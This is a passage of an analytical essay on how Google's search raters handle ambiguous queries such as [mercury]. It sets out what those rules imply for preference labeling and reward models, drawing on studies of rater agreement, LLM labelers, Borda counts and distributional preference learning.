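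Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks, in which the assistant had to discover preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the current user's preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. The task is closer to discovering a user's intent than to choosing between meanings, but it involves the same decision about whether to ask.

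More reasoning did not give ordinary models the same judgment. When the researchers raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above the low setting, the model asked very few questions, and its answers did not consistently improve.

All the users in these tests were simulated. When the researchers compared the simulated users' decisions to accept or reject an answer with those of human annotators, the two matched in 72 of 89 cases. That supports the correctness scores more than the estimates of the burden on users, since a simulated user does not get annoyed by a fourth question or close the window. The researchers call testing with real users an important next step.

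### How raters score a generated summary

For some searches, Google also gives a single answer called an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model and shown with the usual links. Search Engine Land reported that the September 2025 edition of the manual added examples for features such as AI Overviews, and quoted a Google spokesperson as saying that the update did not change the rating guidance. Raters therefore score these summaries under the ordinary Needs Met rules.

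An AI Overview fits Google's description of a block that shows content directly on the results page, so its own text should play a large role in its rating. In some tasks, raters judge only the block or only the pages it links to. The Page Quality slider always applies to a landing page, so it does not measure the quality of the Overview's text.

Two examples in the manual appear to be generated summaries, judging by Google's use of the words "overview" and "response". In the first, a user in Santa Cruz, California, wants to compare the non-dairy options at two ice cream shops. The response mentions one sorbet at one of the shops and gets a Fails to Meet rating. The query is clear, but the response leaves out most of what the user asked for.

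The second example is closer to the problem of several meanings. A user in Las Vegas enters [how much does a camel cost]. Google says the user might want to know the price of buying a camel, locally or around the world, or the cost of looking after one. It rates the result Moderately Meets because the information is a helpful starting point but does not fully address what a user in Las Vegas might want.

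This could mean that raters should lower a summary's score if it leaves out some reasonable intents. But Google also says that the user most likely wants a price near Las Vegas, so the rating may instead reflect a lack of local information. In either case, the example is about different intents behind one meaning, since everyone who enters the query means the animal.

Google does not appear to tell raters that a summary must cover several interpretations. An excellent summary about the planet can fit the definition of Highly Meets for the query [mercury] even if it never mentions the element. A summary that covers both can also get Highly Meets, but nothing higher, because the query has no dominant interpretation. A rater might even prefer the planet-only summary for its extra detail.

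A block that serves only one group of users cannot get Fully Meets, the top rating, and including something for a second group may not be enough. For [museum of modern art], entered in Manhattan, a block with details for visitors also links to the museum's website. It still gets only Highly Meets, because an ordinary web result would give more information to people looking for the website.

Raters can also reward a page that covers many interpretations. For the query [micheal jordan], Google considers a LinkedIn page listing every member with that name very helpful to people looking for one of them. Much like a list of search results, the page lets each user pick out the right person and ignore the others.

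A summary that covers only the planet does little harm on a results page that also has links about the element and the insurance company. In a chat, that summary may be the whole response. Labelers using Google's definition could still rate it Highly Meets, even though, with the invented shares, 60 percent of the people who wrote the prompt would not get what they wanted.

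## How well raters judge what other people mean

A rater who doesn't know of Mercury the insurance company will not notice that a summary for [mercury] leaves it out. Google's five classes all depend on such knowledge, because raters have to estimate what strangers mean from a few words. No public study seems to have tested how accurately raters apply the classes. But researchers have tested related judgments by comparing raters with each other and with the people who did the searches.

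### How much searchers differ

Researchers who tested search systems used to assume that a query stands for one need. Spärck-Jones, Robertson and Sanderson (2007), in *Ambiguous requests*, wrote that experience with search engines shows this is far from true. Sanderson (2008), in *Ambiguous queries*, described a class of ambiguous words that earlier research had barely explored. He found that these words are common in queries and more ambiguous than other types, and noted that researchers lacked test collections with ambiguous queries.

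The percentage of queries that are ambiguous depends on how rare a meaning can be and still count, so a single figure would not mean much. If the British aircraft counts as a meaning of [mercury], very few one-word queries have only one meaning.

Teevan, Dumais and Liebling (2008) examined relevance judgments and search logs in *To Personalize or Not to Personalize* and found that for some queries everyone was looking for the same thing, while for other queries people wanted very different results.

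In a larger study, *Potential for Personalization* (2010), Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz asked Microsoft employees to mark at least 40 results for a query as highly relevant, relevant or not relevant to them personally. Participants took some queries from their own searches that day and chose others from a prepared list, preferably ones that interested them. The researchers collected 699 sets of judgments for 119 queries.

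For 131 of these sets, the participants also wrote down what they wanted. Their goals for [cancer] ranged from information about treatments to information about the astrological sign, which are two interpretations in Google's terms. But people also disagreed when they seemed to want the same thing. Three participants wrote almost identical goals for [microsoft], asking for information about the company. Of the 40 results, 26 were rated relevant by at least one of them, but two or more of them gave the same rating to only six of those 26. The company's homepage was the only result that all three rated the same.

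A rater could therefore identify the right interpretation and still misjudge what a particular user would find helpful. The written goals were often too vague to explain the difference. One participant expanded [UW] to "information about UW", which could mean the University of Washington or the University of Wisconsin. The example of [microsoft] may also exaggerate the disagreement, because people who work at Microsoft probably have more specialized reasons to search for it than most users.

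A single list of results can serve people well even when they disagree about which results are relevant. Teevan and her colleagues scored lists with a measure that gives more credit for relevant results near the top and equals 1 when the order is ideal for one person. For two people who judged results for [slr digital camera], the best shared list scored 0.97 and 0.96. The search engine's actual list scored 0.52 and 0.23, so a better shared list could provide most of the possible improvement for both people. As the group grows, the best shared list gets worse for each person.

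Inferring what users want from click logs, instead of having raters guess, can make users look more alike than they are. When Teevan and colleagues analyzed about 2.4 million searches, clicks varied less from person to person than the explicit judgments did, probably because people tend to click whatever is near the top of the results.

### Strangers compared with searchers

Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, tested the expectation that the person who typed a query judges its results better than a stranger does. Paid assessors in the United States submitted 23,530 queries from their own Google histories over 19 weeks. In six later experiments, the assessors saw two lists of ten results and chose the one they would prefer if they had entered the query. Each query went to its owner and five randomly chosen strangers,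 and the screen did not show owners which queries were theirs.

In five experiments, Chouldechova and Mease made one list worse on purpose. They gave an assessor +1 for choosing the better list, 0 for no preference and −1 for choosing the worse one. Owners scored higher on average than strangers in all five, although the differences were small, from 0.003 to 0.049, and statistically significant in only three.

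Even a small difference can change how many assessors an experiment needs. To show that one list is better at the usual level of statistical confidence, the number of assessors n must satisfy:

n > (1.96 × s / m)²

Here m is the average score and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. Because m is squared, raising the average from 0.05 to 0.06 reduces the number of assessors needed by about 31 percent if s stays the same. The table shows the number needed in each of the five experiments.

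| How the researchers made one list worse | Owners needed | Strangers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Used results from much further down Google's ranking | 19 | 24 |
| Swapped two results near the top with two lower ones | 191 | 322 |
| Inserted two lower results near the top | 60 | 60 |
| Inserted one lower result in fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 |
| Removed the third word of the query before searching | 24 | 43 |

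Strangers did worst, relative to owners, when the researchers removed a word from the query. They were also more likely than owners to choose the worse list in that experiment, whereas with the results from further down the ranking they more often had no preference. For example, the researchers removed "Mastercard" from [Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty]. A stranger would have to guess whether that word mattered to the person who typed it, who presumably knew.

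Chouldechova and Mease took Google's own ranking as the standard of quality, so their experiments showed only that owners agreed with Google more often than strangers did. Owners had also searched for the same queries on Google before, so some may have recognized the better list. The first experiment in the table reduced this problem by using two lists that both differed from Google's original.

The sixth experiment tested a real change that Google was considering. Human assessors had earlier rated it fairly negatively, but data from live users were much closer to neutral. When the researchers repeated the comparison, strangers again disliked the change and owners were roughly neutral. Chouldechova and Mease could not publish the details, so nobody outside Google can check this case. If their account is right, adding more strangers would not have corrected the result, because strangers tended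 to make the same mistake.

Even searchers, who may know exactly what they want, can misclassify their own queries. *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries* (2012) describes one group that classified the intent behind other people's queries and another that classified queries its members had just entered. Neither approach gave satisfactory results, and the paper concludes that both groups poorly understood the task despite detailed instructions.

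The same problem could arise in any labeling project that depends on written definitions. Google's raters at least have to pass a test before they start, but a test based on Google's examples measures only whether they classify queries as Google does.

### Agreement among raters

Raters can agree and still be wrong about what the user meant. If five raters all think that [mercury] means only the planet, they agree perfectly but overlook everyone who wanted something else. Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability and validity of query intent assessments*, pointed out that earlier studies of query intent had measured how well assessors agreed, but not whether they had identified what the searcher wanted.

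Agreement is easier to measure because it does not require finding the searcher. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. If two raters each call half of all pages relevant, they will agree on half the pages by chance. If they actually agree on 80 percent of pages, κ is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

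In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated the judgments for 43 queries from a widely used test collection. Eight academics who study search, two per query, graded short passages on the same four-level scale as the original assessors. In groups that included the original assessor, agreement (κ) was only 0.11 to 0.19. It rose to about 0.3 when the researchers merged the four grades into two, relevant and not relevant, which suggests that some of the disagreement was about how relevant a passage was.

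The collection doesn't state what the searcher behind each query needed, so Parry and colleagues asked the annotators to write down the need they had imagined. For a query about the types of dysarthria, a speech disorder, that result from cerebral palsy, one annotator imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined someone with medical knowledge who needed only the link between the two conditions, and this annotator rejected almost every passage. Both understood the words the same way, but their agreement on this query was κ = 0.06.

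For the query [is cdg airport in main paris], both annotators imagined that the user wanted nearly the same thing, to know how far the airport is from the city. They disagreed about passages that partly answered the question, and their agreement was low (κ = 0.08). Raters can thus interpret a query correctly and identify the right intent but still apply different standards to the passages.

Giving annotators the same written statement of the need did not even out agreement across queries in a test by Parry and colleagues. They used three queries on which annotators had previously shown low, middling and high agreement, wrote two statements for each query, and gave one to each half of the annotators. Agreement was still higher for the middling query than for the low-agreement one, by 24 percent in one half and 46 percent in the other. From the middling query to the high-agreement one, it fell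 by 8 percent in one half and rose by 19 percent in the other.

Parry and colleagues conclude that the wording of the query is the main cause of disagreement, whatever statement comes with it, but three queries are little evidence for that. They also compared different queries, so their results do not show how much a written statement improves agreement on the same query. The annotators wrote the statements themselves, so even perfect agreement would not show that anyone had understood the original searcher.

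Disagreement about individual results mattered less when the researchers compared whole search systems. They ranked the systems using the original judgments, then using many mixtures of original and new judgments. The average correlation between the rankings was about 0.90, where 1 means the same order. This supports Google's practice of combining many ratings to compare versions of its search engine. Combining ratings works best when raters make different mistakes, which they apparently did not do in Chouldechova and Mease's sixth experiment.

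### Language models as raters

Microsoft had replaced much of this human work by the time Google published its current manual. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had used language models alongside expert human labelers for most of its offline measurements since late 2022. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) explains how Bing tested the models.

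Employees, contractors and members of the public marked results from their own searches as good, neutral or bad, mostly at or near the time of the search. This gave Microsoft about 2.5 million pairs in which the searcher preferred one result to the other. A labeler judged a pair correctly by giving the preferred result the higher score. The table compares three groups of people with GPT-4.

| Labelers | Accuracy, relative to typical crowd workers | Cost, relative to typical crowd workers |
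|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | Same | Same |
| Best crowd workers | 19% higher | 5 times as much |
| Microsoft employees | 24% higher | 8 times as much |
| GPT-4 | 28% higher | One twentieth |

Thomas and colleagues did not publish the underlying accuracy figures. If typical crowd workers had judged 60 percent of the pairs correctly, a 28 percent increase would put GPT-4 at about 77 percent. Retraining parts of Bing's ranking system on the model's labels produced about six months' worth of improvement at once.

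The test was easier for the model because Microsoft's data included descriptions of what the searchers needed, which removed much of the guesswork about meaning. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the labels would be less accurate for an ordinary sample of queries without such descriptions. Google's raters get the query, the locale and sometimes a location, so GPT-4's result does not show that a model would be better at estimating how many users mean the boat engine company.

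In a separate experiment, the researchers measured how much such descriptions help. They had GPT-4 judge 3,000 pairs of queries and documents from a public test collection whose assessors had written the queries themselves. Across 32 versions of the instructions, agreement (κ) between the model and the assessors ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. A short description of the query's meaning raised κ by only 0.01 on average, and a longer statement of what counted as relevant raised it by 0.06. But one of the queries was [hubble telescope achievements], which is fairly clear without an explanation, and a description would presumably help more with an ambiguous query like [mercury].

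Asking the model to score a page's topic and trustworthiness before giving an overall score helped most, raising κ by 0.21. Telling it that it was a search quality rater lowered κ by 0.04. Wording also mattered, since 42 paraphrases of the best instructions produced κ values from 0.50 to 0.72. Microsoft could choose among such versions because it had searchers' own labels to test them against.

Another version had GPT-4 imitate five raters in one response, which lowered κ by 0.13. The experiment did not test whether a developer could learn how a population divides over an ambiguous query by having one model play several people, but it gives little reason for confidence that this would work. Saparina and Lapata's untrained model also tended to repeat one reading of an ambiguous request across separate attempts.

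Later systems are better than GPT-4 at many tasks, but the human labels used to test them can become the limiting factor in those tests. Parry and colleagues ranked passages by their annotators' combined grades, then scored that ranking against the original assessors' judgments, as they would for a search system. The annotators scored 0.81 on a scale similar to the one Teevan and her colleagues used. The best search systems based on language models scored between 0.78 and 0.80.

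These systems rank passages instead of labeling them, but both tasks require judging relevance. Since other competent people reached only 0.81, Parry and colleagues suspect that a system scoring much higher would be fitting the original assessors' personal views. Systems based on language models also changed position more than other systems when the researchers replaced the original judgments with new ones.

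Labels from real searchers, such as Microsoft's, are a better standard, but they do not measure what share of users intends each meaning. One searcher can say what she meant by [mercury], but a researcher has to ask many people who typed that query to learn whether most of them meant the same thing. A model given a description of each searcher's need could match every searcher's labels and still be poor at predicting which need is most common.

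Microsoft had trained assessors relabel a sample of the model's recent work each week to detect changes in its performance. Large changes in how often the assessors and the model disagreed were rare, and when Microsoft investigated them, the model was right as often as the assessors.

### Training, pay and time

Working conditions also seem to affect accuracy in the Bing figures. Microsoft recruited and trained its best crowd workers for the task and supervised them closely, while its typical workers had minimal training. The best workers were 19 percent more accurate and cost five times as much. The comparison does not separate the effects of training, selection and supervision, so it does not show that higher pay alone makes people better at judging queries.

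Google's raters get substantial preparation, judging from the one first-person account. The writer for Zyppy spent about two weeks, on and off, studying for and passing the tests, with practice tests and other material besides the manual, and considered this training the most valuable part of the job. Raters also sign strict confidentiality agreements that limit what they can say about how they work.

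A rater who spends five minutes finding out what else [mercury] can mean will complete fewer tasks than one who goes with her first thought. If an employer measures speed more closely than accuracy, raters have a reason to skip the research. The employer may not be able to tell from the scores that they did, because a page about the planet would probably get the same rating either way.

Jobs at rating companies can also end suddenly. The Zyppy writer was working for Appen, one of Google's vendors, when Google ended its contract. To the writer's knowledge, no quality raters were left in North America, but that is one former rater's impression, and Google had counted about 7,000 there in November 2023. If raters elsewhere took over American queries, they might judge them less accurately. In the study by Parry and colleagues, annotators from other countries generally had difficulty with queries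 about American subjects.

According to the same account, Google now also uses raters' judgments to evaluate and train experimental features such as AI-powered search. A rater who checks a long generated answer may have less time to consider whether the user meant something else.

### Misjudging a meaning and overlooking it

A rater can misjudge how common an interpretation is or fail to think of it at all. These errors affect scores differently.

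A rater can at least learn from a page about Mercury boat engines that the company exists. She then only has to estimate how many users are looking for it, but if her estimate is too low, she may rate the page up to two levels too low.

Suppose a rater gets the homepage of the Americans with Disabilities Act for the query [ada] and does not know that the dental and diabetes associations use the same initials. She won't learn this from the page. She may decide that everyone wants this website and rate it Fully Meets, although no result for [ada] should get more than Highly Meets. Overlooking a meaning can therefore raise the scores of pages about the one she knows, unlike underestimating a meaning, which lowers the scores of pages about it.

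Parry and colleagues encountered a similar problem in a pilot study with the query [dog day afternoon meaning]. The user might want to understand either the film *Dog Day Afternoon* or the phrase, and annotators who didn't know of the film found the query hard to interpret. The researchers then let annotators look up unfamiliar subjects with a search engine, which is also Google's main way of keeping raters from overlooking meanings.

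Using several raters helps with both errors, but in different ways. If some raters overestimate the share of users who want boat engines and others underestimate it, their average may be close to the truth. With an overlooked meaning, it is better to combine the raters' knowledge before they give scores. If each rater has a probability u of thinking of a second meaning, and they work independently, the probability that at least one of n raters thinks of it is:

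1 − (1 − u)ⁿ

If each rater's chance of thinking of the second meaning of [ada], u, is 0.4 (an invented value), there is about a 92 percent chance that at least one of five raters will think of it. But if they never compare notes, on average three of the five will still rate the homepage without considering that meaning. Giving all five the same list of meanings before they start would correct this with little extra work. A language model could suggest additions, though some might be meanings that hardly anyone has in mind.

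Testing the five classes directly would require asking many people who had typed the same query what they meant, then comparing the share who meant each thing with the class raters gave it. If 6 percent of 400 people who typed [mercury] wanted boat engines, the usual margin of error would be about 2.3 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish the boat engine meaning from one that only one user in a thousand has in mind.

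Researchers outside search companies have trouble finding so many searchers for one query. In *Potential for Personalization*, only 17 of the 119 queries had judgments from six or more people. Google's classes also have no numerical limits, so researchers could not mark every class as right or wrong. They could still check whether raters put the meanings in the right order and how often raters left out a meaning that many users had in mind.

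## What the classes would add to preference labels

Google's raters have rules for queries with several meanings. Ordinary preference labels don't show the developer how a labeler interpreted the prompt, so even careful labelers can train an assistant to give the wrong kind of answer.

### One prompt, three responses

Suppose that 60 percent of the people who write "Tell me about mercury" mean the planet and 40 percent mean the element. (These invented shares are simpler than the earlier ones.) The assistant can cover only the planet (response a), only the element (response b), or both in less detail (response c).

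| Response | Value to users who mean the planet | Value to users who mean the element | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| c | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

On average, c is the best response. But suppose each labeler adopts one meaning without saying so, in the same proportions as the users. The 60 percent who think of the planet prefer a to c and c to b, and the other 40 percent prefer b to c and c to a. Response a therefore wins 60 percent of its comparisons with either b or c.

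A reward model fitted to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks *a* first, about 0.27 points above *c* and 0.54 above *b*. The assistant then learns to write about the planet, which is useless to 40 percent of the people who asked.

Improving c would not help, because the labelers who think of the planet would still choose a even if c were worth 0.99 to everyone. A comparison records which response a labeler prefers, but not how much worse the other one would be for her.

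Real labelers may not settle on a meaning. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that on ambiguous tasks people may form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. Some votes for *a* might then reflect the wording of the responses or the order in which the labeler saw them.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects labelers' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. The meaning a labeler has in mind is one example, and her income or the standard she applies can be others.

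They proved that ordinary training on comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, which takes its name from a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats an alternative:

BC(y) = average of P(y beats y′) over the alternatives y′

The counts for the three responses about mercury are 0.6 for a, 0.5 for c and 0.4 for b. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of responses is equally likely to appear.

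In the researchers' example, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. The few who need the grant would benefit greatly from hearing about it. Mentioning the grant has the higher average benefit, but leaving it out has the higher Borda count, because the majority's preference decides most comparisons even if it is weak.

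The Borda count gives the same ranking as average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. The mercury example doesn't meet this condition, because the value of response a depends entirely on the user's meaning, while response c is worth the same to everyone, which is the reason for writing it.

Siththaranjan and her colleagues also proved that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone. To see why, suppose c were worth 0.5 to everyone instead of 0.7. Every labeler would make the same choices, but the best response would now be a. A developer who saw only the choices could not tell the two cases apart.

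One solution, which doesn't require anybody to list meanings, is to have labelers score responses instead of comparing them. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model trained on numerical scores with standard least squares does learn the average value. Of the three responses, c would then rank first, with an average of 0.7.

This works only if labelers split between the meanings in the same proportions as users. If 80 percent of labelers thought of the planet, a would average 0.8 and beat c, even though only 60 percent of users wanted the planet. Labelers also differ in how they use numerical scales, which is one reason to prefer comparisons.

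As a remedy, the researchers propose distributional preference learning, which keeps the comparisons but has the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range suggests that people judged the response in different contexts. The researchers tested the method on data in which some labelers had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, and they did not tell the model which standard applied.

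The developer can then rank responses by a score near the bottom of each range. The researchers tried this on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model ranked the harmful response higher for 25.1 percent of the prompts. One of the new models, using the lowest 1 percent of each range, did so for 13.4 percent. It judged helpfulness with 66.2 percent accuracy, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary model.

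The same cautious ranking would favor c in the mercury example, because the bottom of its range is 0.7 and the bottom of a's range is 0. But the new models learn from comparisons too, so the ranges they predict depend partly on assumptions about the shape of those ranges. Ranking by the lowest 1 percent also gives rare meanings a lot of influence. A response worth 1 for 98 percent of users and 0 for the other 2 percent would lose to one worth 0.3 for everyone. Google's separate class for unlikely interpretations exists to prevent such results.

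### How much disagreement is about meaning

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two public sets of labels that keep each labeler's judgment. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored the responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. Leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, labelers disagreed about which response was better in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs.

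The researchers read samples of these pairs to find out why. One pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

In this table, a prompt is underspecified if the two responses reflect different but valid interpretations of it. One such prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a request to imitate database software. One response described itself as a server, and the other displayed a command line and waited for input. If the samples are typical, such prompts contributed to disagreement in roughly 8 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 5 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs.

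Words with two distinct meanings are rarer still. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries from five sets used to test language models. It labeled only 1.87 percent as ambiguous (for example, "What is a transformer?"), 18.27 percent as missing essential information and 76.17 percent as open-ended. A query could be in more than one category.

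The share of queries judged ambiguous depends heavily on how ambiguity is defined. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) reports that human annotators found about 56 percent of the questions in one collection of Google searches ambiguous. They looked for every reading that would change the answer, presumably including differences of date or place.

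Classes for interpretations would therefore directly affect a modest share of labels. Classes for user intent could affect many more, because a student and an expert may write the same open-ended prompt but want answers of different lengths or technical levels.

A reward model's scores could in theory show when labelers disagree, since a 60–40 split should produce a smaller gap in scores than a unanimous choice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether small gaps identified the pairs with strong disagreement, on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Models that gave each response a single score reached 0.40 to 0.49, even when their training data included every labeler's choice. Models that predicted a distribution of scores reached 0.55 to 0.65, which is still unreliable.

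Developers can also lose evidence of a split before training starts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), another public set of labels, collected three to five judgments for each task and kept the three that agreed most. This is a sensible way to remove careless work. But if five labelers compared a with b in the mercury example, the three remaining votes would always be unanimous, favoring a about 68 percent of the time and b the rest. No task would show that people had understood the prompt in two ways.

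### Telling labelers the context

Malaviya and his colleagues also tested what happens when evaluators know more about the user. They wrote context for 1,881 queries as follow-up questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might be that the user has high blood pressure. Another follow-up question is whether the user means Apple the company or the fruit.

Human evaluators compared responses from three pairs of models, with three evaluators judging each example. In the first setting, the evaluators saw no context. In the second, only the evaluators saw it, and in the third, the models also had it when writing their responses. The table shows how often the evaluators' judgments matched the majority judgment, excluding ties.

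| Models compared | No context | Context for evaluators only | Context for models and evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

Agreement rose every time, but only the increase from 66.0 to 74.7 percent was statistically significant. A lot of disagreement remained, since this measure gives 67 percent when two out of three people agree. Language model judges' agreement rose significantly in every case.

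Context also reversed two of the three rankings. Without it, people preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49 percent to 40, with the rest ties, and Jamba 1.5 Large to Gemma 2 27B by 54 percent to 39. When both models and evaluators had the context, people preferred GPT-4o by 53 percent to 33 and Gemma by 49 percent to 34. When only the evaluators had it, people still preferred Gemini and Jamba, so the reversals among human evaluators seem to have come from the responses the models wrote with context. Language models acting as judges, however, did reverse their preferences on the original responses when given the context.

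Evaluators with context also attributed a smaller share of their choices to style, length or other surface features, a difference of 5 to 7 percentage points. This is useful for labeling because someone who does not know what a user needs may instead choose the response that reads better.

These evaluators knew what a particular user wanted, which Google's raters do not. The experiment supports giving labelers a stated meaning, but it does not test whether they could estimate how many people intend each possible meaning of a query.

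In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models can use a stated context. They had GPT-4 Turbo create more than 20,000 examples in which the better of two responses becomes the worse one when the context changes. Existing models benefited from the context but sometimes failed to use it fully. A fairly small model trained on these examples did better than GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers suggest that if models can judge responses well in a given context, it may make sense to have annotators specify the context of ambiguous prompts instead of ranking the responses.

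### What labelers could borrow from search raters

Search practice offers several ways to do this. None of these studies tested Google's classes on preference labels, so the suggestions below are the author's own.

The simplest addition is to list a prompt's meanings before anyone judges a response. A labeler who has written down "planet, element, insurance company" for "Mercury" is less likely to assume that everyone means the planet. But making the list takes time. *CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that people took up to 15 to 20 minutes to prepare one complex ambiguous question, with the conditions under which each answer is correct. When GPT-4o drafted the conditions from Wikipedia passages and people corrected them, the average fell to 5 to 7 minutes.

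That is still long for one comparison, but every labeler who gets the prompt can use the same list. The main risk is that people who only check a draft will not notice what it leaves out. Li and colleagues argue that the drafts reduce annotators' subjectivity, but the drafts may also lead every annotator to miss the same things.

Labelers could also judge for users in general instead of for themselves. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) chose the answer they would prefer to receive. Ten of them repeated the task three days later and chose the same answer in only 68 percent of 75 comparisons. Asking for personal preferences is reasonable if the assistant will serve the labeler, but not if it will serve strangers.

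We can at least ask people to judge for somebody else. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators read a description of a user and decided which of two responses to a coding prompt served that user better. Judging for a population is harder because its members want different things, and the instructions have to say precisely what to do about a minority. If every labeler considered only what most users mean by "mercury", response c would lose every comparison with a, instead of 60 percent of them. To choose c, labelers have to consider what each response is worth to both the majority and the minority.

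A class for meanings to ignore would keep the list of interpretations from growing too long. Someone who asks an assistant how to kill a Python process wants to stop a computer program, and a response should not get credit for also discussing snakes. Google's "no chance" class covers such cases. Its "unlikely minor" class would be useful for meanings that a few people intend but most answers should leave out.

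Each label could also record the meaning the labeler assumed. Google's sliders do not capture this, but assessors at the Text Retrieval Conference judged every page separately against each listed need. With this record, a developer would see that 60 percent of labelers chose response a because they were thinking of the planet. If users turned out to mean the planet more or less often than labelers assumed, the developer could reweight the existing labels instead of collecting new ones.

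Finally, labelers could score how well a response fits a meaning of the query separately from how good the response is, much as Google separates Needs Met from Page Quality. Suppose a labeler prefers a clear response about Mercury the planet to a muddled one about mercury the element. Her choice alone does not show whether she thought the planet was the right subject or preferred the writing. With separate scores, the developer could fix the muddled response without teaching the assistant that users don't want to read about the element.

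### The search rule needs a term for coverage

Copying the Needs Met rule itself would not solve the mercury problem. The planet and the element are both common interpretations, so a very helpful response about either gets Highly Meets, and responses a and b tie. Response c is a little less helpful to each group and would probably get Moderately Meets, or at best tie with the other two.

An assistant trained on these ratings would have no reason to prefer a to b. If it chose between them at random, its answers would be worth 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 it gets by always writing about the planet. The tie does little harm in search because both pages can appear in the results. When the user gets only one response, the rating also needs to reflect how many people the response serves:

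value(y | x) = Σₘ P(m | x) × V(y | x, m)

P(m | x) is again the share of users writing the prompt x who mean m, and V(y | x, m) is the value of response y to those users. This sum gives the last column of the first table in this section. Pitis and colleagues define the overall value of a response by a sum of the same form.

Labelers would supply V by scoring each response under each meaning on the list. Ranking the responses under each meaning would not be enough, because a ranking again hides whether c is worth 0.7 or 0.5. The shares could come from somewhere else, and they need not be very precise:

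| Share of users who mean the planet | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Response c is best whenever the planet's share is between 30 and 70 percent, so a labeler who can tell that neither meaning accounts for more than 70 percent of users doesn't need to decide whether the share is 55 or 60 percent. Google's verbal classes are almost enough for this judgment, but a labeling project would have to set a numerical threshold for its dominant class, because 51 percent and 90 percent call for different responses.

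The sum also limits how many meanings a response should cover. Suppose a third meaning accounts for 2 percent of users, and c is worth nothing to them and 0.7 to the other 98 percent, or 0.686 on average. Adding the third meaning is worthwhile only if the longer response is still worth more than 0.686 to everyone. Google's advice to err on the side of considering an interpretation reasonable suits a list of links better than a single response, where each extra meaning adds text that the other users have to read past.

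Zhang, Knox and Choi created preference labels with a similar sum that gives every known answer to a question equal weight. They simulated a user for each answer and ranked the assistant's possible replies, including clarifying questions, by the share of these users who eventually got the answer they expected. If a direct answer and a clarifying question tied, the direct answer ranked higher. Models trained on these labels scored about 5 percent better than models trained on ordinary ones, on a measure that combines finding all the expected answers with avoiding wrong ones. Equal weights are a reasonable start, but they treat a question whose users split 95–5 between two answers the same as one whose users split 60–40.

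### Whether models can supply the likelihoods

Someone would still have to estimate the shares for each prompt, and a developer with millions of prompts would like a language model to do it. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, in which a model rewrites a question in several clearer ways, groups the versions with the same meaning, and estimates how likely each meaning is. For a question about whose face is on the ten-dollar bill, the American bill should get a higher probability than the Canadian or Australian one.

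The researchers then calculated the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and tested whether it was higher for ambiguous questions than for clear ones. The table shows how often an ambiguous question scored above a clear one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50 percent. When the method did not use estimated likelihoods, it weighted each meaning by the number of rewritten questions that expressed it.

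| Type of question | Without estimated likelihoods | With estimated likelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 65.1% | 67.0% |
| Database requests | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| Questions about images | 63.2% | 60.5% |

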